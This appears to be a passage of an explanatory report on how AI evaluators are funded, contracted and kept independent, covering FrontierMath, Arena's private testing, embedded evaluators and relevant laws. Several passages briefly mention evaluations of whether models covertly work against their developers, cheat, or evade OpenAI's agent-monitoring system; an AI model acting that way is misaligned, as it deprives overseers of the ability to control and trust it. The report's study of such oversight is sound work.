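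None of this shows that OpenAI trained on FrontierMath. Branford and Kraft argue that such deals undermine the conditions for trustworthy benchmarking, and write that this behaviour "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". That seems too strong, since Epoch AI could still run the test itself. When it tested the version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025, the model solved only about 10% of the problems. The public learned of this lower score only because someone other than OpenAI could run the test. The difference from OpenAI's own result could have an innocent explanation, since the released model was not the one OpenAI had tested in December, and OpenAI may have used more computing power or a different selection of problems.

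Epoch AI has since changed some of its practices. In 2025 it added a harder set of 50 problems and withheld 20 of them entirely from OpenAI, including the questions. It now commits to disclosing any sponsorship or data-access agreement with industry, and asks for full editorial control over anything it publishes. It still works with developers. Its engagements for 2026 include testing a Google DeepMind system on FrontierMath and auditing the benchmark's data with OpenAI, in a year when it had to correct many errors in the problems.

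According to the same page, Epoch AI invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI shares as part of a diversified portfolio. It reasons that the shares will rise if AI becomes very important, giving it more money when its work matters most. This is a sensible hedge, but it creates a less familiar conflict of interest, because an organisation that measures AI progress gains financially when investors believe progress is fast.

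### Private testing on Arena

Arena depends on developers to supply the models that make its leaderboard worth visiting. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated whether the biggest developers got favourable treatment in return. They combined records of about two million head-to-head votes on Arena, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025.

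"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that Arena let a few developers, most notably Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon, test many versions of a model in private and withdraw the scores they did not like. In the most extreme case, Meta tested 27 versions of Llama 4 in a single month.

Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. Every Arena score includes some random error, because it depends on which visitors voted and what they asked. Suppose a developer enters 27 equally good versions, and the random error in each score has a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will, on average, be about 20 points above the versions' true level, an advantage over a rival that enters only one version.

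Some versions of a model are better than others, and picking a good one is ordinary product development, but this justifies the score only if the public gets the version that earned it. Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that the model on the leaderboard was the one a developer had released. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said in an interview quoted by Branford and Kraft that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit", and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

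Visitors' questions and votes are also valuable as training data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. They based these estimates on how many battles each provider's models took part in, and Arena showed some companies' models far more often than others. When they trained a model on different data mixtures, increasing the share of Arena data from zero to 70% raised its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a separate test built from similar questions.

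Arena had also dropped 205 of the 243 models from its battles without announcing it, although its official list of retired models had only 47. Of those dropped silently, 64% were open-weight or fully open-source. The removals could affect Arena's ratings, which it calculates with the Bradley-Terry model. This method assumes that the chance of one model beating another depends only on the difference between their ratings, so Arena can compare two models that were never paired from their results against others. But if many models leave and visitors' questions change over time, the remaining results may not support those indirect comparisons.

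Arena disputed the study, saying that any developer could submit as many models for testing as it liked, so it was not unfair that some submitted more. It also argued that publishing scores for unreleased models made no sense, because nobody else could test them. It objected that the large gain from training on Arena data was on ArenaHard, where a language model judges the answers, and not on Arena itself. But it agreed to change how it chose which models to show.

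The objection about ArenaHard is fair, and the experiment can't be used to estimate how many places a developer would gain on the real leaderboard. The reply about equal access is weaker. Singh and colleagues say the policy was unstated and that they learned of it only by asking Arena's organisers in late 2024. Even if every developer had known, a wealthy one could afford to build and submit many more versions. Singh and colleagues proposed publishing every score permanently, including those of private versions, and setting a public limit on simultaneous private tests, such as three per developer.

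The critics also have an interest in the outcome. Several of them work at Cohere, a developer that competes on Arena, and they began their investigation after noticing that Arena showed one of Cohere's models less often than its rivals' models. They disclose this, and Arena itself released the data on most of the battles they analysed, so others can check much of the work.

Singh and colleagues think the problems may have built up gradually, as an academic project made one concession after another to large companies. They do not allege that anyone bought a ranking. Arena became dependent on developers without charging them, and now that it sells them evaluations, it also has revenue to lose.

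### Firms that sell training data

Scale AI has a more direct commercial link to the companies it ranks, because it sells them training data. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* named OpenAI and Cohere among the customers whose models also appeared on Scale's leaderboard. In June 2025, Meta, whose models are also on Scale's private rankings, bought 49% of the company.

Even a firm that keeps its test questions away from its data business might favour its own customers. The people who write its training data have their own tastes in answers, and if they also judge the test, they may prefer models that learned those tastes from them. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* simulated this with two language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in place of two firms' human experts. Each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions. The researchers trained one new model on GPT-4o's answers and another on Claude's, had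 both respond to 805 new questions, and asked GPT-4o and Claude to pick the better response to each.

| Judge | Preferred the model trained on GPT-4o's answers | Preferred the model trained on Claude's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 407 | 396 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 314 | 489 |

Changing the judge from GPT-4o to Claude moved 93 of the 803 recorded preferences, or nearly 12%, towards the model trained on Claude's answers. In the kind of rating Arena uses, that model went from 7 points behind to 81 points ahead. The researchers report this as a "self-bias" of 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude, and suggest that the two judges may differ in how biased they are. But both percentages come from dividing the same 93 preferences by different totals, so the experiment gives no evidence that one judge is more biased than the other.

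The simulation shows that a firm can favour its customers without cheating or leaking questions, but not how large the effect is among human experts. Language models are known to prefer text like their own, and people with varied backgrounds may share far fewer preferences. A firm could reduce the risk by using separate people for the two jobs. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* also proposes that private evaluators publish a statement of their financial links with developers. This would be particularly useful for a withheld test, because outsiders can't read the questions to see whether they favour anyone.

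### What a supporter can take away

Evaluators can depend on developers for access to models as well as for fees. In CNBC's report, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asks what happens to an auditor who writes an unfavourable report: "Is my business going to dry up?" An evaluator with no paying clients has a similar reason to worry about losing access to models.

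*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) examines who controls the money, computing and model access that an evaluation needs, and whether whoever controls them can withdraw them. It treats a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control because the funder can't take it back at will during the funded period. It treats free credits from a developer as only partly under the evaluator's control because the developer can stop them. By this standard, METR is more independent in its grant funding than in its free use of developers' models.

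The researchers applied the framework to twelve African evaluation projects and to three joint tests by an international network of government institutes. Evaluators who designed a test but relied on others for the resources to run it were at most partly independent. In one joint test, for example, Kenyan researchers built tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, while Singapore and Britain led the testing. The published record doesn't show Kenya running any models. Twelve projects are too few to show how common this is, and the study could include only projects with enough documentation. But the distinction between designing a test and being able to run it again applies to well-funded evaluators too.

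Philanthropic money can create its own conflict of interest. Leicht points out in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that the donors who fund many prominent evaluators also fund policy groups that campaign for governments to require evaluations. Opponents can then portray the campaign as an attempt to create work for the donors' other grantees. Leicht also worries that evaluators have reasons to look for dramatic results, which attract the press and donors. Developers may not object, because a report that their model is alarmingly capable also advertises it.

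This account of the incentives is plausible, but Leicht does not measure how often they change a finding. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is a small piece of evidence against the account, because METR could have led with its most dramatic estimate but instead told readers that none of its estimates was robust. Leicht proposes separating the people who do evaluations from those who campaign for them. Evaluators would become ordinary businesses with less of a mission, and government institutes or civil society groups would hire and direct them.

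### How changing who paid changed pollution audits

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from factories in India. The state of Gujarat required many polluting plants to have a private auditor measure their emissions each year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), randomly assigning about half of 473 plants to a new system for two years.

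Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, so the plant could neither choose a lenient auditor nor threaten to stop paying a strict one. Other technicians back-checked a random sample of the plants by repeating the measurements soon after the audit. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

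The old system produced largely worthless reports. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when 59% did. Suspiciously many of the reported readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied with the standard. The plants also reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer rely on false reports to hide it.

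The experiment is strong evidence that auditors respond to who hires and pays them, since chance decided which plants entered the new system. But Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so the main result doesn't separate the effects of the central pool, the random assignment of auditors, and the fear of being caught in a back-check.

Some of this would be hard to copy in AI. A technician can return to a chimney with the same instrument and expect a similar reading, but two competent teams can test the same model and get different results because they used different prompts or harnesses. A back-check would also need a second team with access to the same model and, for a withheld test, the same questions, which would increase the risk of a leak. Random assignment needs enough qualified auditors to choose from. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a small number of specialised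 private evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, many of which focus on particular risks. If only one of them can test a model's knowledge of dangerous biology, that test cannot be assigned at random.

### A common fund

In Tech Policy Press, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie propose a fund like Gujarat's central pool. Each leading AI company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million at 2025 levels. The fund would choose and pay the evaluators, so no developer could reward a favourable report with another contract.

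They model it partly on Germany's TÜV inspection bodies, which began when more than 20 business owners formed an association to inspect steam boilers after a fatal explosion in 1865. They cite Enron, the energy company that collapsed in the early 2000s, as a warning. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud.

Five companies paying at these rates would raise between $50 million and $250 million a year. That would greatly increase funding for a field in which METR's $71 million over six months was exceptional. Contributions rise with developers' spending, so the fund would also grow as the companies build more.

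Under the proposal, developers would no longer pay their own evaluators directly, but the industry would still pay for its own scrutiny. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the developers' own Frontier Model Forum should start the fund and that an independent non-profit should run it. Although developers compete, they may all prefer evaluators who ask for little access and avoid awkward subjects. If contributions are voluntary, a company could leave after a damaging report, or a few companies could pay while the rest benefit from greater public trust in AI. A compulsory levy would prevent both, but a government would have to impose it.

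Koivula and Tlaie anticipate some of these problems. They want input from civil society, minimum qualifications for evaluators, and a protected way to report interference. Evaluators that work with only one company would have to rotate after a set period. Like random assignment, rotation is difficult because a new evaluator has to learn how the developer's systems work and there are few evaluators to choose from. The fund would prevent developers from withholding fees, but it would not by itself give evaluators access to models, so a developer might still withhold an early version of its next model.

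Developers have started to support pooled or government funding in principle, but in practice they pay evaluators directly. According to CNBC, Anthropic said it would pay for Accenture staff to work inside the company because the work was urgent, but that long-term funding should come from "pooled or government sources". Anthropic is also discussing an arrangement in which METR and other non-profits would use their own money to try out parts of the same approach.

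Direct payment may become harder to replace once laws are built around it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* quotes an Illinois law that requires large developers to "annually retain a third party" to audit their compliance. The requirement creates steady demand for auditors, but each developer hires its own, as the plants in Gujarat did.

### The case for public money

The people who benefit from a good evaluation include the model's users, rival developers, regulators and anyone a dangerous model might harm. Few of them would pay for it, because they benefit whether they pay or not. Economists usually treat this as a reason for government funding. The argument applies most strongly to tests with no obvious commercial buyer, such as tests of whether a model would try to evade human control. A bank may pay to learn which model handles its documents best, and investors can see a business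 in selling that information, but the bank has much less reason to pay for research into risks that everyone shares.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make a related case for steady funding from outside the developers. Because leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, they want evaluators to keep writing new tests and to hold some back under strict access controls. They call on governments and philanthropists to expand this work at government institutes and at organisations such as METR, Epoch AI and Apollo Research. They also list RAND, their employer and the report's publisher, which could benefit from the advice. They disclose that language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the first draft, directed by human researchers.

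*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* distinguishes four approaches: development by government agencies, by agencies working with contractors, by outside organisations with government grants, and by AI companies. It proposes choosing between them by asking who is capable of the work and then who is suitable, since the organisation with the most knowledge may also have the greatest conflict of interest. A government agency may be the only suitable choice for a test that needs secret information about weapons. A grant to a university might work just as well for a test of coding ability and cost less.

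Public funding also has risks. A government may want its country's AI companies to succeed, or may cut an institute's budget after an election. An evaluator that relies on one ministry has a reason to avoid findings that would embarrass that ministry. In the United States, a large public programme also looks unlikely for now. CNBC reports that President Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and has signalled that he will leave companies alone. An evaluator funded by a mixture of public, pooled and philanthropic money would still face these pressures, but with several large funders it could keep operating if it lost one.

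### When a grant pays only for the first version

How a funder gives money can matter as much as who the funder is. Many grants pay for a particular project, such as a new benchmark. This suits a published test fairly well, because users can find errors and run the test at their own expense. The evaluator behind a withheld test must itself run each new model, investigate complaints about the answer key, and write new questions when the old ones leak or become too easy. Writing questions is expensive if each one takes an expert many hours. If the grant covers only the first version, the evaluator has to find other funding for this work, and a developer may be the most willing to pay.

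Funding for maintaining a benchmark can be small. Epoch AI lists a $70,000 grant from Coefficient Giving in March 2025 for improvements to FrontierMath, and no other donation for its maintenance that month. Pilots of new benchmarks received $200,000 from one individual donor and a further grant from Schmidt Sciences. Funders may find new tests more appealing than repairs to old ones.

General support avoids this problem because the evaluator can decide how to spend it. Epoch AI gets most of its donations in this form, and every.org passes donations to METR without restrictions. But donors usually give general support to organisations they already trust. A newcomer has to start with project grants, and may have no money to maintain its test once people rely on it.

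## What contracts and laws let evaluators see and publish

Even an evaluator with secure funding needs a developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and in return the developer often asks for a say over what the evaluator publishes. A private report can earn the evaluator a fee and lead the developer to fix a fault, but it does little for the evaluator's reputation or influence because almost nobody can read it. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators more freedom, then had to negotiate what they meant by it.

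### What OpenAI's contracts keep confidential

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reprints excerpts from the company's contracts with outside evaluators, which are some of the most detailed public terms. Under these terms, evaluators may use their work for non-commercial research and publication if they disclose no confidential information without OpenAI's permission and OpenAI approves the publication in writing beforehand.

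The contracts define confidential information broadly. It includes whatever the evaluator learns about OpenAI's business, technology or research while doing the work, the evaluator's own work product, and the terms of the contract. It also includes every output of a "non-public model" and anything the evaluator discovers by using one. A model is non-public if OpenAI has not released that version by the proposed publication date.

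Suppose an evaluator tests an early version of a model in March, OpenAI releases a later version in April, and the evaluator wants to publish in May. The version it tested was never released, so the evaluator's results are still confidential, even though millions of people may be using a closely related model. The same applies to versions without safeguards, which evaluators often need and developers rarely release.

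The excerpts are illustrative and seem to come from more than one contract, so they may not all bind the same evaluator. The least restrictive one ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, and exempts non-commercial research on the publicly available version. Two years is still a long wait when developers replace their models several times a year.

The contracts may also affect who owns test content. Under the publication clause, either the evaluator keeps the rights to its work product, or OpenAI holds them and licenses some uses back to the evaluator. In the second case, an evaluator who writes new questions for the job might not own them. None of the excerpts bars OpenAI from training on an evaluator's questions, although OpenAI offers zero data retention "where needed".

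OpenAI says it reviews evaluators' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Checking accuracy also helps evaluators, because a developer can spot mistakes about its own systems. But a developer can correct those mistakes by commenting on a draft, without the power to block publication. OpenAI lists reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular that were published after its review, but the list doesn't show how many findings evaluators dropped or softened because they expected an objection.

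Developers also choose which findings to repeat in their system cards. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, OpenAI wrote that it reports outside evaluators' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant".

### From the September pledges to the October negotiations

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 12, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check that Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment (whether a model pursues the aims its developer intends) during and after training. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

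Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Reuters also quotes Amodei as saying that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI as supporting "editorial independence" a few days later. OpenAI added that evaluators and developers should agree on scope and access before testing, and that developers should be able to protect sensitive information. Both conditions are reasonable, but a developer could use either to avoid an awkward subject.

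On September 18, Anthropic named Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first embedded evaluator. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators can observe models during training, follow decisions about how to build and release them, and speak directly to employees. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and that it was still working out many of the details. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the deal is not exclusive, so Accenture can also work for other developers.

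In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies were still asking for strict editorial control on October 5. One of the two said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by October 8. These sources are anonymous and describe unfinished negotiations, but Reuters also saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. That restriction matches the excerpts OpenAI had published a year earlier.

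Anthropic told Reuters the description did not fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. For new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it did not want the right to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

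Anthropic's distinction puts new evaluators at a disadvantage. An established evaluator can point to years of critical reports, while a new one has to build its reputation on reports that Anthropic approved. A company's caution with people it does not know is understandable, but the public doesn't know them either. OpenAI's reply is hard to reconcile with its 2025 contracts, which required written approval before any publication. Either its practice has changed or it sees a difference between approving a report and approving every word of it.

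According to Reuters, the developers worried most that an evaluator's staff would take proprietary information to a rival. They discussed having their own employees watch embedded teams at work and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Both measures would probably reduce leaks. But employees may speak less freely in front of a colleague, and an evaluator limited to one developer at a time would earn less, depend more on that client and have fewer chances to compare models.

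### A pilot with deep access and little disclosure

Evaluators had already accepted tight limits on publication in exchange for better access. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to review OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents between July 21 and August 11, separately from the Hugging Face inquiry. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could read internal code and documents and speak with some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and they worked on OpenAI-issued devices that never left the building.

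OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary. They also let OpenAI redact sensitive information and could not independently disclose the redactions. If the summary omitted a subject, readers could not tell whether the evaluators had found nothing or OpenAI had removed their findings. METR and Redwood expect future evaluations to be more transparent.

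Working on the developer's equipment also puts withheld tests at risk, because an evaluator who runs unpublished questions on a company laptop puts them on a machine that the developer controls. The arrangement protects OpenAI's secrets but not the evaluator's, although secure computing could in principle protect both.

### OpenAI's four agreements in November

On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators for a first phase of embedded work. In its announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI offered them "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". These include source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training). The four agreements differ considerably.

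| Evaluator | Task | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the employees they can speak to |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | One training run; OpenAI and METR have agreed only provisionally on a second assessment |
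| Transluce | Examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Six weeks; no publication of results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Analyse the internal workings of models to monitor and debug training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will also publish findings |

Apollo disclosed the most about its terms. Thezvi's newsletter post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes the announcements at length, includes Apollo's disclosure rules. Apollo will publish two reports with its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions it could not assess. OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. This is a clear improvement on the summer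 pilot, in which evaluators could not independently disclose redactions.

The rule on interviews is more restrictive. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week. If Apollo can confirm this from the logs, it could report it, subject to any redactions. If there are no logs and OpenAI declines to attest to it, Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that information was missing, but probably not that the monitor had been off for a week. The rule does protect OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, since engineers can be wrong about systems they do not run.

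Apollo can suggest which OpenAI employees it meets, but OpenAI makes the selection, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a report by TechCrunch. Managers may choose the person who knows the most about the subject, or the one most loyal to the company. OpenAI can also withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the evaluation team.

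METR appears to have more freedom within a narrower task. It can set its own priorities within the selected training run and choose which searches and experiments to try. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the assessment was less extensive than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed in October. The proposal also called for access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying the same questions. According to thezvi, METR had also wanted to analyse internal incidents.

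In September, Altman promised evaluators the access of an employee, but the agreements give them less. They can't read OpenAI's internal chat, OpenAI limits whom they can question, and their access lasts weeks or months, whereas Amodei pledged ongoing access. thezvi's more serious criticism is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was the first job Amodei gave embedded evaluators in his essay. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also regard the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise, and argue that the terms make it easy to hide things. They know the company well but have a grievance against it.

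Their dismissal could affect what evaluators learn. OpenAI's stated reason, as thezvi describes it, was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. Whether or not the decision was fair, other employees may now be more cautious with evaluators, so even an evaluator with excellent contract terms could find them unwilling to share information.

Still, no law forced OpenAI to sign any of these agreements, and it chose well-regarded evaluators. It also plans to give Transluce about eight more weeks in early 2027, with broader access and information on how evaluation results influence model release decisions. Anthropic has moved in a similar direction. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reported in November that embedded evaluators had begun work there. thezvi's later post, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judged that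 neither company had fully delivered employee-like access, partly because even a well-meaning developer has intellectual property to hide.

### Trade secrets, hazards and unwelcome findings

Developers have good reasons to keep some information confidential. Source code, training methods and the composition of training data are trade secrets, valuable because rivals do not have them. An embedded evaluator could learn in a month what a competitor would pay a great deal to know. Reuters points out that technology companies generally bar the firms they work with from sharing this kind of information without consent.

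A trade secret can also be the best evidence of a risk. One of Apollo's tasks is to find out whether training gave OpenAI's models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. To prove its answer, Apollo might have to describe exactly what OpenAI rewarded, information its rivals would also want. Publishing the conclusion but redacting the evidence is a sensible compromise, provided that Apollo can tell readers what kind of evidence is missing. It would be better still if a second evaluator could see the unredacted report and confirm that the evidence supports the conclusion.

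Some information is hazardous whoever holds it, such as details of an unrepaired security hole, a prompt that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, or test questions about making a pathogen. Evaluators and developers should usually agree about whether to disclose such information, because disclosure would mainly harm other people. A security hole is much less hazardous once the developer repairs it, so delaying publication is often enough. Questions about pathogens stay dangerous, so an evaluator may never be able to publish them.

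Other findings are neither secret in this sense nor dangerous. If an evaluator reports how often a model cheated, that a developer missed a commitment, or that the evaluator had only two days on site, neither rivals nor attackers learn much they can use. Such findings can still hurt a company, particularly one preparing to go public at a trillion-dollar valuation. OpenAI's contract excerpts don't distinguish these findings from trade secrets, because the excerpts define most confidential information by how the evaluator obtained it rather than by the harm disclosure would do.

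OpenAI's limit of thirty quotations in the Hugging Face report shows how hard it can be to classify a particular edit. The agents' raw reasoning is commercially valuable because a rival can train a model on large quantities of it, but another seventy short passages would probably not have helped anyone do that. Reuters reported that the investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. Some of these edits may have made the report fairer or easier to read, but emphasis and tone are not trade secrets, and they influence what readers remember.

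Apollo's agreement addresses this problem by barring redactions made only because a finding is unfavourable. This is the right principle but hard to enforce, because almost any unfavourable finding about a model includes some technical detail that a company could call confidential. A neutral person with access to the disputed passage could decide whether the stated reason was genuine. Without such a person, the evaluator's strongest protection is the right to tell readers that it disagreed with a redaction.

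### Conditions for calling an evaluator independent

Evaluators have tried to set common terms so that none has to bargain alone. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, wrote the AEF-1 standard, which sets minimum conditions for access to the model, payment that does not depend on the results, and recusal of people with conflicts of interest. A common standard helps mainly by making it harder for a developer to choose whichever evaluator asks for least, though a developer can still hire one that does not follow the standard.

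On the day Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture, more than 100 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter about embedded evaluators. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, the letter's minimum conditions are that frontier developers should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that no payment or reward should depend on the evaluator's findings. Reuters, apparently describing the same letter after it had passed 200 signatures, reports that the signatories also want evaluators to control their findings, have broad access and be protected from retaliation.

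The condition on payment is the easiest to meet. OpenAI already promises that no payment depends on an evaluation's results, but it can still hire someone else next time. The condition on other business is harder to meet. Accenture helps companies and governments adopt AI, so it benefits when they trust the products it is evaluating. Any other significant work for Anthropic would also break the rule. According to a report in The Information cited by thezvi, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire remains separate from OpenAI, but a company that might one day be for sale has a reason to stay on good terms with a potential buyer.

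An evaluator can face doubts about its independence even if it refuses developers' money, as METR does. Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, have pointed to METR's ties with Anthropic's investors and staff, AFP reports. Recusal could address some personal ties, but many people in this small field have worked together, so a strict recusal rule might leave too few qualified evaluators.

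*Frontier AI Auditing* instead proposes grading the evaluation itself, using four AI Assurance Levels. These range from audits of particular systems over a limited period to continuous verification that should work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. Readers could use the levels to judge how much confidence an audit deserves, which they cannot do from the word "independent" alone. OpenAI's November agreements would presumably rank towards the lower end, since they are short and OpenAI controls much of the evidence. An audit at the highest level would need far more access than any of the four evaluators has received, and would probably cost far more.

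### What governments require

Government evaluators can also lose control of their findings. In June 2026, the US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was ordered on security grounds to stop publishing its reviews of AI models. Security is a strong reason to withhold a working attack or questions about weapons, but a weaker reason to withhold whole reviews, because an evaluator can usually report how a model performed without explaining how to misuse it. Officials can still act on an unpublished review, but the public loses a source of findings that did not depend on a developer's approval, and CAISI loses the chance to build a reputation through its published work.

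The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leading AI executives signed in September, lists independent evaluation among its four safety measures. The one-page document does not explain how developers should arrange the evaluations, according to Reuters. OpenAI cited the accord when it announced its November agreements, so the accord may already have created some work for evaluators. But it gives them no right to publish and no protection for their test content.

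SB 315, the Illinois law on yearly outside audits, requires developers to hire an auditor, so demand for this paid work does not depend on their goodwill. But the auditor checks compliance rather than testing a model for unknown faults. It might confirm that a developer ran the tests it had promised without asking whether they were any good. The duty to hire an auditor also does not, by itself, entitle that auditor to publish everything it finds.

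Compliance audits are also only as useful as the documents they check. thezvi claims that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53, California's frontier AI law, while keeping a separate policy that it actually treats as its own. If companies do this, an auditor could truthfully report full compliance with a document that has little influence on decisions. Embedded evaluators could notice the difference because they would see how the company makes those decisions.

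Amodei now wants legislation to require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. Such a law would create steady demand for evaluations and could stop a developer from ending an evaluator's access after a critical report. Its effect would depend largely on who chose the evaluator and who settled disputes over redactions. Amodei's support is notable because his company would have to comply, although large developers can afford to comply more easily than small competitors can.

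The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) offers evaluators the most protection, though signing it is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, while Meta refused. For models that could cause large-scale harm, signatories agree to use qualified outside evaluators before release, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they search for an evaluator and cannot find one. This creates some paid demand for evaluators, but the second exception matters because there are so few of them.

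Signatories also agree to give a number of outside evaluators free access to these models after release. They promise not to train on the inputs or outputs of those tests without the evaluators' permission, which directly protects test content. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators for publishing their findings, provided that the evaluators test responsibly and follow the developer's disclosure policy. That policy can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days, or longer in exceptional cases, such as when publishing a finding would materially increase the risk. Developers get no general right to approve what evaluators write. These protections cover free access after release, but the disputes of autumn 2026 were about evaluators working inside the companies, often on models that nobody outside could use.

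## Formal models of how secrecy changes an evaluator's return

Even if a developer promises not to train on test questions, the evaluator still has to decide whether to publish them. Researchers have modelled this decision and developers' responses to it mathematically. Their models can show which assumptions make secrecy worthwhile, but not how large the effects are in the real market, because nobody has measured most of the quantities involved and the modellers choose values that seem reasonable.

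### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a test that reached everyone who might use it would be worth 1 to its evaluator in the first generation of models. With each new generation, the test keeps a fraction g of its value as models get better, and a fraction k of that as its questions leak into training data. If the test reaches a fraction a of its possible audience, it is worth a in the first generation, a × gk in the second, a × (gk)² in the third, and so on, for a total of a/(1 − gk).

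In a hypothetical example, a published test reaches its whole audience (a = 1) but loses 40% of its value to leakage in each generation (k = 0.6). A withheld test loses only 5% per generation (k = 0.95) but reaches half the audience (a = 0.5), because fewer people can use, cite or check it.

| Effect of rising ability | Lifetime value, published | Lifetime value, withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress (g = 0.9) | 2.17 | 3.45 |
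| Fast progress (g = 0.4) | 1.32 | 0.81 |

When models improve slowly, leakage ends the published test's usefulness, so secrecy is worth losing half the audience. If they improve quickly, they outgrow both tests within a few generations, and the evaluator loses readers to protect questions that would soon have been useless anyway. The two tests are equally valuable when g is about 0.77.

The example so far ignores running costs, and a fairly small one can cancel the benefit of secrecy. Suppose the evaluator spends 0.1 per generation running the withheld test, while users run the published one themselves. With slow progress, the evaluator would run the withheld test for 11 generations, until it was worth less than it cost to run, and would gain 1.73 after costs, compared with 2.17 from the published test.

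The audience matters just as much. A government institute that reports to a few officials loses almost none of its audience by withholding a test, so a stays close to 1 and secrecy nearly always increases its return. A university group that depends on other researchers using its benchmark may lose most of its audience. Comparing scores on published and withheld tests gives a rough estimate of k, and records of how long tests lasted reflect g and k together. The lost audience is harder to measure because there is no record of citations and corrections that never happened.

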